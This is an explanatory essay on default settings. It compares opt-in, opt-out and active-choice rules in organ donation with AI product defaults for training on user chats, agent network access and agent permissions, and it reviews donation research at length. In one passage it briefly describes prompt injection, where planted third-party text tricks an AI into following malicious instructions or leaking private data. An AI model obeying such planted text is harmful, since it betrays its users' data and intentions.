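# Opt-in and opt-out defaults: what organ donation evidence says about AI features and data sharing

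## Defaults in organ donation and in AI products

A default is the setting that applies to a person who does nothing. Many people never change defaults, so whoever chooses the default decides the result for them. Organ donation is the best-known case. Countries that presume consent to donation after death record far more consenting people than countries that ask for it, and policy writers often cite this difference to show how much defaults matter. Companies that sell AI products now make similar choices for their users, such as whether conversations are used to train the next model, whether an assistant can reach the internet, and whether a program can run commands without asking first. Whether the organ donation evidence applies to these choices depends on what a default changes in a hospital and in software.

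### Opt-in, opt-out and active choice

Under an opt-in rule, the setting is off until the person turns it on. Organ donation in the United States works this way. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Organ Donation* (2006), the default there is nondonation, and surgeons may take organs only with express consent from the person in life or from the next of kin after death. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a program that writes and runs software on a user's instructions), has an opt-in rule for internet access. It starts without network access, and the user has to enable it, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

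Under an opt-out rule, a setting is on until the person turns it off. For organ donation, people also call this presumed or deemed consent. Nearly all of the United Kingdom uses this rule, so the starting position for an adult who has recorded no decision is that donation should go ahead, according to the NHS's *Understanding consent for organ donation*. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", which lets the company train on a user's conversations and is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

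Active choice removes the default by requiring the person to answer yes or no before going on. New Zealand puts the donor question on its driving licence form, and the transport agency doesn't issue a licence card until the applicant has ticked one of the two boxes, according to NZTA's *Organ and tissue donation*. The nearest AI equivalent is the permission prompt. In Manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code shows the user most commands before running them and waits for an answer. That answer may cover a single command, whereas the New Zealand choice stands until the driver changes it.

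Some designs appear to require an active choice but still have a default. The UK once added a compulsory donor question to driving licence applications, but one of its three boxes read "I do not wish to answer this question now", and anyone who ticked it got the default (UK government, *Driving up organ donations*). In 2025 Anthropic told existing users of its chatbot Claude that to keep using it, they had to choose by 8 October whether to share their chats for training (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). According to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, new users saw the same choice at signup with sharing already on, which made it an opt-out default, though one with better notice than usual.

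"Opt-in" can also describe very different designs, from a toggle three menus deep to a tick box on a form that everybody has to fill in. Kessler and Roth (2025), in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, gave 1,043 Massachusetts residents the chance to change their real donor status. They randomly showed some people a box they could tick or leave blank, and others two buttons, one of which they had to press. Forcing an answer produced no more registrations than the box did, yet 27.1 per cent of the people who arrived unregistered signed up during the study. Asking people at all seems to have mattered more than forcing them to answer, so an opt-in rate means little unless we know whether people were asked.

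### From a death to a donation

About 600,000 people die in the UK each year, but only around 1 in 100 die in circumstances that allow organ donation, usually in intensive care or an emergency department and mostly after a sudden brain injury, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The Journey Through Intensive Care and the Gift of Organ Donation* (2019). When doctors plan to test for brainstem death, or to withdraw treatment that no longer helps, they refer the patient to a specialist nurse. The nurse checks the Organ Donor Register and then talks with the relatives, whose objection stops the donation even under the opt-out law. If they agree, the nurse takes a medical history and the organs are offered to transplant teams. Surgeons retrieve the organs only after doctors have confirmed the death. A patient who lives longer than three or four hours after treatment is withdrawn cannot donate.

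The default affects only the step in this sequence where the nurse finds no recorded decision, and donation depends on all the other steps too. Kessler and Roth put the share of US deaths suitable for transplantation at 1.5 per cent. That amounted to about 35,000 to 40,000 people a year, while the country averaged 7,228 deceased donors a year.

### Three kinds of AI setting

**Sharing conversations for training.** *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six train on what users type and what the chatbot replies. Anthropic was the only one of the six that required users to opt in, until it switched to an opt-out default in 2025. Defaults can also vary within a company. OpenAI has training on by default for personal accounts and off for business workspaces and for developers who build on its models.

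Turning off data sharing does not fully undo its effects. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that a Claude user who opts out keeps new chats out of training and withdraws stored chats from future training runs, but that the data stay in models Anthropic has already trained or begun to train. By contrast, a registered organ donor who changes their mind before death loses nothing by having waited.

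**Capabilities that carry risk.** These settings determine what the system can do. OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to features whose dangers the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, such as network access for Codex. The usual danger is prompt injection, in which a third party plants text that tricks the AI into following malicious instructions or revealing private information. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the label together with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts or disables live web access, agent features and connections to outside services. Because users have to turn this protection on, those who do nothing stay exposed, and a count of settings that are "off by default" would miss that exposure.

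An agentic permission lets an AI system act, for example by running a command or sending a message, without asking each time. It differs from a capability because it governs when the system must stop and ask, and a user can grant either without the other. By default, Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder but asks the user before going further. Claude Code used to ask before most actions. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on several of its plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). This changed the reviewer for users who had never touched the setting. Because actions are still reviewed when auto mode is on, the comparison with a donor register is less exact than it first appears.

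Who can change these settings varies, but more people are involved than in organ donation, where a legislature sets the default and the individual can depart from it. The company that offers the product chooses the built-in setting and can change it for everyone at once. A business administrator can then override that choice. In Claude Code, for example, an organisation can set the starting mode for its staff or remove auto mode altogether. Microsoft gives administrators more control over the experimental agent features in Windows: they are off by default, and only a device administrator can turn them on, which does so for every user of that device, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Users decide the rest, which in recent preview versions of Windows includes whether a given agent may open personal folders always, never, or only after asking.

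Defaults make user counts harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If a survey found all 550 using auto mode, that count would reflect the company's decision, and it would be unclear how many employees had chosen the mode themselves.

### How much a default changes, and which default is right

Uptake is the share of people for whom a setting is on. Let *o* be the share who leave an opt-out setting and *i* the share who join an opt-in one. Uptake is then 1 − *o* when the setting starts on, and *i* when it starts off. The default effect *D* is the difference between them:

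*D* = (1 − *o*) − *i* = 1 − *o* − *i*

If 5 per cent opt out and 15 per cent opt in, *D* is 1 − 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.80, or 80 percentage points. *D* is 1 when nobody changes the default, and 0 when uptake is the same under either default.

If every person either makes sure the setting is on, makes sure it is off, or keeps the default, then *i*, *o* and *D* measure the shares of people in those three groups, respectively. This interpretation fails if some users resent being enrolled and so leave a setting they would have joined unprompted. These users count in both *o* and *i*, so *D* equals the share who keep the default minus the share who reject whichever default they are given. The formula also requires *o* and *i* to come from comparable people. Two countries differ in much besides their donor law, as do the customers of two AI companies, and a *D* calculated across them includes the effects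 of all those differences.

*D* does not show which default is right, though people often argue as if it did. If 5 per cent of people leave one setting when it is on by default and 15 per cent join when it is off, while 15 per cent leave another and 5 per cent join, *D* is 80 points for both. But people who care enough to act favour the first setting by three to one and oppose the second by the same margin. Even these ratios reveal little about the views of the other 80 per cent, who may be content, indifferent or unaware that the setting exists.

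The Institute of Medicine argued that in organ donation, silence amounts to consent only if the person knows that a choice is open, has reasonable time to object, understands how to object, can do so easily, and would not suffer badly for objecting. A very large *D* can occur whether all of these conditions are met or none are. Choosing a default therefore requires other evidence: what the silent people would say if asked, how much harm a wrong setting does in each direction, and whether they can undo it.

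### Pass-through

Recorded status is what a donor register or settings page shows for a person, whether or not that person ever made a decision. Pass-through is the portion of a change in recorded status that appears in the final outcome, such as transplants, data used or actions taken. It equals the change in the outcome divided by the change in recorded status, with both measured as shares of the same group.

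A hypothetical country shows how small it can be. Of 100,000 deaths a year, 1,000 occur in conditions that allow donation. Under opt-in, 15 per cent of people register. Under opt-out, 5 per cent object, which leaves 95 per cent presumed to consent, so *D* is 80 percentage points. Relatives always make the final decision, and every case in which they agree produces a donor.

| | Opt-in | Opt-out |
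|---|---|---|
| Suitable deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recorded as consenting | 150 | 950 |
| Relatives agree, among those recorded as consenting | 90%, or 135 | 64%, or 608 |
| Relatives agree, among the others | 50%, or 425 | 0%, or 0 |
| Donors | 560 | 608 |

Recorded consent rises by 80 percentage points and the number of donors rises by 48, which is 4.8 per cent of the suitable deaths. Pass-through is therefore 4.8 ÷ 80, or 6 per cent. It is low because the relatives of unregistered people already agreed half the time under opt-in, so most of the people newly recorded as consenting would have become donors anyway. Relatives in this country also find presumed consent less persuasive than signed consent.

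Recorded willingness to donate organs can rise while donations fall. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates* reports that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig told a parliamentary committee that the share of Germans carrying a donor card rose from 22 per cent in 2012 to 40 per cent in 2022, while the donation rate fell. Many other things changed over those ten years, so the figures don't measure how much an increase in recorded willingness affects donations, but they are a reason not to infer donation rates from registrations.

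AI settings have different steps between status and outcome, so there is no reason to expect the same 6 per cent, or any single figure. No relative is asked to approve the use of an account's data for training, though an account whose owner seldom types anything contributes little data whatever its setting. Network access has no effect until somebody gives the agent a task that uses it. An agentic permission applies to every action in a session, so a default that the user never looked at can govern hundreds of actions, whereas a donor's recorded status is used at most once.

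## Registered consent and actual donations under the two systems

The contrast between opt-in and opt-out countries became famous through *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), an article in *Science* by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They found that the default had a large effect on people's choices in a hypothetical experiment and on consent rates in national registers, but a much smaller effect on the estimated number of people who actually became donors.

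### The 2003 study

Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined that they had just moved to a new state where residents were not donors by default, and could confirm or change that status. A second group read the same story, but with residents as donors by default. A third group had no starting status and had to choose. Under opt-in, 42 per cent agreed to be donors, compared with 82 per cent under opt-out and 79 per cent with no default. The default effect *D* was therefore 1 − 0.18 − 0.42 = 0.40, or 40 percentage points.

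The third group, which was asked directly, did not differ significantly in its answers from the opt-out group. The opt-in default therefore seems to have lowered consent, while the opt-out default added little. Changing the answer took one mouse click, so effort explains little of the gap.

These answers had no real consequences, however. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed this experiment and three later ones in *Does changing defaults save lives?* In one of the later experiments, 2,069 Dutch adults could also answer "I don't know". Consent was 64 per cent higher under opt-out than under opt-in if those answers counted as accepting the default, but only 24 per cent higher if they were excluded. In another, researchers gave 4,005 British adults the chance to go on to the real donor register. The opt-out wording raised stated consent by 53 per cent, but fewer than 1 per cent completed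 a registration.

Johnson and Goldstein then collected register data from 11 European countries. In the four opt-in countries, the share of people who had joined the register was 4.25 per cent in Denmark, 12 per cent in Germany, 17.17 per cent in the United Kingdom and 27.5 per cent in the Netherlands. In the seven opt-out countries, the share who had not registered an objection was 85.9 per cent in Sweden, 99.98 per cent in Austria and at least 98 per cent in the other five.

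The group means are about 15 and 98 per cent, so *D* = 1 − 0.02 − 0.15 = 0.83, or 83 percentage points. (Johnson and Goldstein's figure of nearly 60 points is the gap between the Netherlands and Sweden, the two closest countries on either side.) The 83-point gap is twice the effect in their experiment. They suggested that the effect is larger in real life because changing one's status is harder, requiring forms, phone calls and letters. When the Netherlands created its register in 1998, it publicised it with more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate did not change.

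Johnson and Goldstein also analysed actual donation rates in 17 European countries from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for transplant facilities, education and religion. They estimated that opt-out raised the rate from 14.1 to 16.4 deceased donors per million people a year, an increase of 16.3 per cent. They cited an earlier study by Gimbel and colleagues, who had included more of Eastern Europe and estimated a rise from 10.8 to 16.9 per million, or 56.5 per cent.

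Opt-out countries thus had more than six times the recorded consent of opt-in countries, but only about one-sixth more donors. If 10,000 people per million die each year and 1 death in 100 is suitable for donation, as in the UK, there are 100 suitable deaths per million people. The 2.3 extra donors per million are 2.3 per cent of those deaths. Dividing this by the 83-percentage-point gap in consent gives a pass-through of roughly 3 per cent.

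Johnson and Goldstein still thought the effect was important, because one donor can supply about three transplants. They estimated that changing the default could add thousands of donors a year in the United States.

### What the Austrian figure counts

The figure of 99.98 per cent means that about 1 Austrian in 5,000 had registered an objection. It is easy to misread as the share of Austrians who chose to donate. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely making a version of this mistake by describing the chart as showing the percentage of people "willing to donate their organs". Ariely attributed the differences to a form at the driving licence office, with a box that people tick to join in some countries and to leave in others.

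Collins points out that there was no such form. This matters because someone who leaves a box blank has at least seen the question, whereas a person can be missing from a register of objections without knowing it exists. The economist Richard Thaler, who helped popularise defaults as a policy tool, at first thought the register data supported presumed consent. He changed his mind after learning that hospital staff in most of these countries still ask the relatives. For them, an unsent objection form is poor evidence of what the dead person wanted.

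The word "registered" still causes confusion. In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) told the Germans they surveyed that 36 per cent of their country was registered, and the Austrians that 99.5 per cent of theirs was. Most of the Austrians counted as registered had done nothing, whereas the Germans had actively signed up.

### Comparisons between countries

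Besides their donor laws, countries differ in how many people die of strokes and road accidents, the most common causes of death among donors, and in how much money and staff their hospitals have.

Abadie and Gay (2004), in *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation*, tried to adjust for such differences across 22 countries from 1993 to 2002. Before adjustment, opt-out countries averaged 17.29 donors per million people a year and opt-in countries 14.19, a gap that was not statistically significant. But the opt-out countries were somewhat poorer and spent less on health care. When Abadie and Gay adjusted for wealth or health spending, the estimated advantage of opt-out grew to about 26 per cent. It stayed between 25 and 30 per cent when they added religion, the legal system, and deaths from strokes and road accidents. It also remained large when they left out Spain,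 which had the highest donation rate.

Countries where people already favour donation may be more likely to pass an opt-out law, and in a comparison between countries the effect of public opinion would then look like an effect of the law. The usual remedy is to compare each country before and after it changes its law, but only Sweden switched during the study. Abadie and Gay instead used blood donation as a measure of public generosity. Countries that gave more blood also gave more organs, but adjusting for this made the estimated effect of the law larger.

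That is some evidence against the objection, though blood donation is a poor guide to how well hospitals find and look after potential donors. Spain shows why hospital practice matters. It adopted opt-out in 1979, but its donation rate only began to rise ten years later. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, link the rise to other changes, including a national network of transplant coordinators. In a comparison between countries in the 1990s, Spain's success nevertheless counts in favour of opt-out.

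Abadie and Gay also modeled how a default could affect donation even where relatives decide. In their model, people vary in how much they want to donate, some are against it, and relatives have only a rough idea of a person's preference. Registering a decision is a burden, mostly because thinking about death is unpleasant. Under opt-in, many who want to donate register, so relatives treat not registering as a weak sign of reluctance. Under opt-out, many who object register, so relatives treat not registering as a weak sign of willingness.

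If *v* and the relatives' error both follow a standard normal distribution and *c* is 0.25, about 18 per cent of people register under either law. Recorded consent is then 18 per cent under opt-in and 82 per cent under opt-out, so *D* is 64 points. The donation rate rises from about 44 to about 56 per cent. Pass-through is 12 ÷ 64, or 19 per cent, well above the 3 per cent in the rough calculation from the 2003 data. Other values produce no effect or a negative one, so the model describes how a default could raise donations but is not evidence that it does.

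By 2019, Steffel and colleagues had found 14 cross-country studies. In these, opt-out countries had donation rates roughly 30 per cent higher on average than opt-in countries. They concluded that presumed consent increases donation but is one factor among many, and urged governments to invest in hospitals and support for families as well.

Fourteen studies of this kind are weaker evidence than you might expect from so many. They draw on overlapping sets of countries over about two decades, so an unmeasured advantage in Spain or Austria would bias many of the results in the same direction. Five made no statistical adjustments, and one of those compared a single Austrian hospital with a single American one. Steffel and colleagues classify three of the 14 as inconclusive or as showing no difference. Dallacker and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison of the wealthy countries in the OECD that also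 found no significant difference in deceased donation.

### Countries that changed their law

Comparing donation rates in one country before and after a change of law removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as religion or culture. But donation rates tend to rise anyway as surgery improves and hospitals get better at coordinating transplants, and most early before-and-after studies did not adjust for this. Steffel and colleagues report in their review that kidney donations rose by 86 or 106 per cent after Belgium's 1986 law, depending on the years compared, and by 565 per cent after Singapore's 1987 law. The Singapore study, however, compared three years under the new law with a period starting in 1970. In Chile, deceased donation was 29 per cent lower in the two years after the law changed in 2010 than in the decade before.

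Dallacker and colleagues tried to separate the effect of opt-out laws from existing donation trends. They identified 39 countries that had adopted opt-out by the end of 2019, but could use only five: Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. Most of the others had switched before reliable international records began in the mid-1990s. In a few, doctors had already been presuming consent before the law changed, so the new law did not mark a change in practice.

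Their model gave each of the five countries its own starting level and yearly trend. It also allowed one step up or down when the law changed, and another for the pandemic years 2020 to 2022. The odds of donation rose by an average of 2.69 per cent a year whatever the law. When the law changed, they fell by 1.67 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from a fall of 6.58 to a rise of 3.51 per cent. The data favoured a model with no step for the law by a factor of about 160. Donation also did not start to rise faster after the switch, as it might have if people needed time to get used to the new rule.

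An increase of 25 to 30 per cent lies far outside that interval. But the interval is for the average effect across all five countries, so a gain in Wales could offset a loss in Chile. It also does not cover the 34 countries without usable data.

*Does Implementing Opt-Out Solve The Organ Shortage Problem?* (Schulze Spuentrup, 2023) studied two of the same five countries and reached the opposite conclusion. It used synthetic control, which combines several countries that kept opt-in into an artificial comparison country, weighted to resemble the country under study before its law changed. The artificial Argentina was 54 per cent Scotland, 27 per cent Germany, and the rest Northern Ireland and Ireland. In the 14 years after its 2005 law, the real Argentina averaged 13.87 donors per million people, 40 per cent more than the artificial one's 9.91. Wales, whose counterpart was mostly Germany and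 Romania, averaged 15.63 over four years, 34 per cent more than its counterpart's 11.64. The analysis ended in 2019 to exclude the pandemic.

She then ran the same procedure on the 12 opt-in countries, where the law had not changed. Relative to how closely each country had matched its artificial counterpart beforehand, Wales diverged more than any of the 12, and Argentina more than all but the Netherlands. If the law had no effect, Wales would come first among 13 countries about 8 per cent of the time, and Argentina would be in the top two about 15 per cent of the time. Neither result meets the usual 5 per cent standard, so they give her conclusion only limited support.

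The two analyses probably differ on Argentina because they rest on different assumptions about what would have happened without the law. Argentina's donation rate was already pulling ahead of its artificial counterpart two years before the law changed, which Schulze Spuentrup attributes to the public debate that preceded the law. If she is right, a model that gives Argentina its own trend underestimates the law's effect, because part of that effect is counted in the trend. If the early rise had some other cause, a comparison with countries where donation was flat overestimates the effect, because it includes growth that was already under way.

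Later events make the Argentine estimate even harder to interpret. Donation rose sharply after 2016, more than a decade after the switch, when a 12-year-old girl who needed a heart started a national campaign. After her death in 2017, Argentina passed another law that weakened relatives' power to refuse. The 40 per cent estimate averages all these years, so it includes the effects of the campaign and the second law.

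England is an obvious comparison for Wales, because the two shared a donation service and England kept opt-in until 2020, but it makes up only 0.2 per cent of the artificial Wales. O'Neill, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in organ donation in England, Scotland and Wales*, describe an early evaluation in which Welsh families' consent rates rose after the new law, but only about as much as in the rest of the UK, and the number of donors hardly changed. A later study, with 33 months of data, however, found that the law had improved consent in Wales. Overall, the Welsh evidence leans towards some benefit, though probably less than 34 per cent.

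Güntürkün and colleagues compared the change in donation rates in six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 (Slovakia, Argentina, Wales, England, the Netherlands and Scotland) with the change over the same years in 18 countries that kept opt-in. A pandemic would distort this comparison only if it affected the two groups differently. Deceased donation rose by 1.21 more donors per million people in the countries that switched, or about 7 per cent, while living donation fell. The increase in deceased donors was not statistically significant (95 per cent interval −0.70 to +3.12).

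The top of that interval is a rise of about 18 per cent, so the result is compatible with Johnson and Goldstein's 16 per cent and with no effect, but not with the 25 to 30 per cent that Abadie and Gay estimated. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, so all their data under the new law come from the pandemic and the recovery.

### England and the Netherlands since 2020

England's opt-out law took effect on 20 May 2020, during the first lockdown. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, had planned its evaluation before the pandemic. Its statisticians projected from the trend since 2015 that 73 per cent of the families approached would consent under the old law, and expected 78 per cent under the new one. They allowed two years for the law to become established, then examined the next 1,161 conversations with families. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Evaluation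 of the impact of opt out legislation on consent rates* (2023) reports a consent rate of 61 per cent.

The statisticians also compared all conversations before and after the change, adjusting for the patient's recorded wishes, ethnicity, religion and type of death, among other things. The odds of consent were 29 per cent lower under the new law, which corresponds to a fall in the consent rate from 66 per cent to about 58 per cent. NHS Blood and Transplant warned that it might never be possible to separate the law's effect from the pandemic's.

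In the government-commissioned *Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019 in England*, McLaughlin, Williams and colleagues (2024) judged it very unlikely that the law had caused the fall. The law took effect while hospitals were reorganising to treat COVID-19 patients. The government had postponed its public information campaign indefinitely, and the donation service had changed its criteria for assessing donors.

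Figures from elsewhere in the UK offer some support for this view. O'Neill and colleagues report that consent in England fell from 68.3 per cent in spring 2019 to 63.2 per cent in spring 2023. In Wales it fell from 63.6 to 56.3 per cent, which a new law cannot explain because opt-out had been in force there since 2015. But Welsh nurses approach only about 35 families a quarter, so a seven-point drop is two or three families.

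The pandemic has become a less convincing explanation because consent has kept falling. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that English families' consent fell from 69 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2025. England had 1,432 deceased donors in 2019, 1,043 in 2020 and 1,207 in 2025. Jansen and colleagues suspect that falling public confidence in the health service is partly responsible for the decline in consent, because the two moved together in a preliminary analysis. *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* (McLaughlin and Mays, 2024) adds that the public still does not understand deemed consent or regard it as equal to a registered decision. Five years of English data show no sign of the increase the government wanted, though none of this proves that the law did harm.

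The Netherlands switched six weeks after England, but it asked every adult to register a choice and recorded those who did not respond as having "no objection". By January 2026, 34 per cent had registered a yes and 31 per cent a no, 24 per cent were recorded as having "no objection", and 11 per cent had left the decision to relatives or to a person they named. Since almost a third refused once everyone had been asked, the tiny numbers of objections in the 2003 data may reflect how few people had faced the question.

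The Dutch figures also cover both registered status and outcome for people who died in intensive care and were medically suitable as donors. Among those whose register entry staff checked, 23 per cent had recorded consent in 2017 to 2019 and 49 per cent in 2022 to 2025, including "no objection". Recorded refusals rose from 18 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, the share of all suitable patients for whom staff obtained consent went from 34 to 36 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. This 2-point rise was about 8 per cent of the 26-point rise in recorded consent, and the true increase may have been zero.

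The number of Dutch donors rose to a record 360 in 2024. Jansen and colleagues do not attribute the increase to opt-out alone, because more people now donate after euthanasia and new techniques let surgeons use organs they once had to reject.

### How large the effect on donation is

| Study | What it compares | Deceased donation under opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Goldstein | 17 European countries, 1991–2001 | 16% higher |
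| Abadie and Gay | 22 countries, 1993–2002 | 25–30% higher |
| Steffel and colleagues | Average of 14 cross-country studies | About 30% higher |
| Schulze Spuentrup | Argentina and Wales with artificial opt-in counterparts, to 2019 | 40% and 34% higher |
| Güntürkün and colleagues | Six countries that switched with 18 that kept opt-in, 2000–2023 | 7% higher, not significant |
| Dallacker and colleagues | Five countries with their own earlier trends, to 2022 | 1.7% lower odds, interval includes zero |

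The two studies that follow several countries through a change of law deserve the most weight on the average effect, because they remove fixed differences between countries, which cross-country comparisons can measure only imperfectly. Both found an average effect near zero, though neither can rule out a small gain. The higher estimate for Argentina and Wales may be right for those two countries but not for others.

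Even a small gain would be worth having. A 5 per cent increase in England's donors in 2019 would have meant about 70 more people, who could have supplied roughly 200 organs. But that gain would be small compared with the effect on recorded status, which was about 83 percentage points, and nobody could have predicted it from the registers.

Opt-out laws may also differ in their effects even when the average effect is near zero. Chan, Gupta and Xu (2026), in *Opt In?*, found that donation increased only where the authorities strictly enforced presumed consent and limited the family's power of veto. Under weaker opt-out laws, the change was negligible or negative.

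## How relatives and hospitals weaken the donor default

An opt-out law changes the recorded status of people who never decided, but in most countries hospital staff also ask the relatives before acting on that status. In *Differential impact of opt-in, opt-out policies on deceased organ donation rates*, Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado (2022) examined when the default affects the outcome if relatives have a say. The dead person may have agreed to donation, refused it or expressed no preference, and the family may be in favour, against or without a known view. Opt-in and opt-out laws lead to different results in only one of these nine combinations, when neither the person nor the family has expressed a preference.

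The default can decide the outcome when the person had no relatives, when staff cannot find them in time, or when the relatives cannot decide. Using data from 21 countries, Molina-Pérez and colleagues found that such cases typically make up between 0 and 5 per cent of opportunities to recover organs. The researchers wrote in The Conversation that the figure is between 0 and 2 per cent in Germany, Denmark, Finland, Spain and the UK. England may not use its default even in these cases. According to *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems*, English staff are advised not to go ahead if no family is available and the register holds no decision.

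Suppose that of 100 potential donors, 15 agreed to donate while alive, 5 refused and 80 did neither. If nobody consulted relatives, there would be 15 donors under opt-in and 95 under opt-out. If relatives decide for those 80 and agree in half the cases, there are 55 donors under either law. Consulting families therefore raises donation under opt-in and lowers it under opt-out. Molina-Pérez and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

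Their calculation deliberately leaves out indirect effects. A new law may prompt families to talk about donation, make hospital staff more willing to approach relatives, or change how those conversations go. It may also let doctors start preserving organs before the family answers. Any large increase in donation from opt-out laws must come from these effects, mostly through changes in what relatives decide.

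### How much authority relatives have

Researchers call a system "hard" if relatives play no part in the decision and "soft" if staff consult them. *Attitudes of European students towards family decision-making* uses a finer scale of family authority. At the lowest level, the family has no role, and at the next it can only report what the person said about donation. At a higher level, the family decides if the person made no decision. At the highest, it can block a donation the person had expressly agreed to.

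Families often have full authority in practice, even where the law presumes consent. Ralph Hertwig cited a 2012 comparison of 54 countries in his testimony to the German parliament, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Nineteen of the opt-out countries let people record a wish to donate, but in 15 of these, doctors overrode that wish if the family objected.

British families fairly rarely overrule a relative's recorded decision to donate, but they often reject presumed consent. NHS Blood and Transplant (2026) counted 167 families in a year who overruled a decision to donate that their relative had registered or expressed. Staff asked other families to support presumed consent, and 602 of them, or 55 per cent, did not.

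The United States has an opt-in default but enforces registrations more strictly. State laws make a registration legally binding, and most of the organisations that recover organs uphold it when relatives object, usually by persuading them but sometimes by going ahead anyway. The Organ Donation Alliance calls this "hard opt-in". Kessler and Roth cite New England figures in which recovery rates were 32 to 44 percentage points higher for registered people, although their relatives may already have been more willing. Enforcement can therefore vary independently of the default, and a registration in the United States can carry more weight than presumed consent in Britain.

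### What relatives infer from a record

Relatives who have the last word usually try to work out what the dead person wanted. *Underlying Wishes and Nudged Choices* (Lin, Osman and colleagues, 2018) tested how much a register entry helps them. In three studies, American and European participants judged how likely it was that a person on the donor register had truly wished to donate. The entry was always the same, but the researchers randomly varied the law behind it. Participants read either that people had to sign up, that people were on the register unless they opted out, that everyone had to choose, or that donation was mandatory.

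Participants inferred a stronger wish to donate when the person had signed up or had been required to choose than when the law had registered them by default. They treated opt-out registration as weak evidence of a wish to donate, like registration under mandatory donation, where the person had no say. The pattern held for participants from both opt-in and opt-out countries, so living under presumed consent did not seem to make people treat a failure to opt out as agreement. Lin and colleagues argue that the ambiguity of default registration contributes to family vetoes. However, their participants were judging strangers, and a bereaved family knows much more about the person.

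In interviews for *Process evaluation of specialist nurse implementation of a soft opt-out organ donation*, a study of the Welsh law, only 15 of 85 family members accepted that doing nothing was a positive choice to donate. Nurses found the idea hard to explain to people who had just received devastating news. Participants in *If I donate my organs it's a gift* planned to register a yes even under an opt-out law, because they thought deemed consent was "wishy washy" and wanted to spare their relatives the decision or stop them interfering.

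When many people register a yes, silence can become evidence against donation. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), about 43 per cent of the UK population has opted in and 3.9 per cent has opted out, which leaves about 53 per cent with no recorded decision. Suppose that 70 per cent of people want to donate and that everyone who registered gave their true view. Of every 100 people, 53 would then be silent, and 27 of those 53, or 51 per cent, would want to donate. A relative who knew only these figures would lower their estimate of the chance that the person wanted to donate from 70 to 51 per cent on learning that the person had recorded no decision.

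The estimate falls because 61 per cent of willing people have registered, but only about 13 per cent of unwilling people have. In Abadie and Gay's model, silence under opt-out was a mild sign of willingness, since only objectors had a reason to register. The British register accepts both answers, and far more people have registered a yes. NHS Blood and Transplant reports that 48.2 per cent of families agreed to donation where deemed consent applied in 2024/25. That is close to the 51 per cent in this example, although families also weigh their own feelings.

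### Strict enforcement and the family veto

Chan and colleagues built a signalling model to explain when each default produces more donors. In the model, this depends on how many people want to donate, how burdensome it is to signal that wish by registering, and how easily the family can overturn the default. Abadie and Gay's model includes the same burden of registering.

Under opt-in, registering takes some effort, so a family that finds a relative's name on the register has good reason to believe she wanted to donate. Under opt-out, a woman who wants to donate has the same status as people who never thought about donation and people who objected but never said so. Her family learns little from that status and may refuse because they are unsure what she wanted. If the law gives the family no power to refuse, donation depends on her status, even if they have doubts.

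When registering takes more effort, a signature is stronger evidence that someone wanted to donate, but fewer willing people sign, so opt-in misses many of them. An opt-out law can recover these donors, but only if relatives cannot treat a missing signature as a refusal. In a country where most people want to donate, a family with nothing else to go on has more reason to guess that the person was willing.

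In a large laboratory experiment designed to test this mechanism, opt-in generally led to at least as many donations as opt-out, except when signalling was costly and the family had almost no veto. A laboratory removes the differences in hospitals, religion and history that complicate comparisons between countries, but it also removes grief and time pressure. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the mechanism can work than of how large its effect is in an intensive care unit.

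To study real laws, Chan and colleagues assembled donation data from many countries and ran an event study. This method lines countries up by the year their law changed, which may be 2005 in one country and 2020 in another, and looks for a break in donation at that point. The study found a rise only under strictly enforced laws that limited relatives' power to veto donation. The researchers also interviewed more than 160 people who work in organ donation across four continents.

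An earlier version of the paper by Chan and colleagues described strict laws as increasing donation, while the October 2026 version describes them as "associated with" increases. The more cautious wording seems right. Governments choose how strictly to enforce a law, and a government willing to override grieving relatives may also be spending more on transplant services. An event study can show that donation rose when the law changed, but it may not separate the law's effect from the effects of other things the government did that year.

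Estimates for single countries only partly fit the pattern. In the analysis by Güntürkün and colleagues, all six countries that switched began with a soft system. Argentina, which restricted the family's power to object in 2018, gained an average of 5.2 deceased donors per million people a year relative to countries that kept opt-in. Slovakia set similar limits in 2017, but its estimate is slightly below zero. Wales kept the family's role and still gained 4.9. These averages combine soft and hard years, and each comes from one country, so they do not refute Chan and colleagues. But they suggest that weakening the family's veto is not always necessary to gain donors and is not enough by itself.

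### Hospital capacity and the Spanish example

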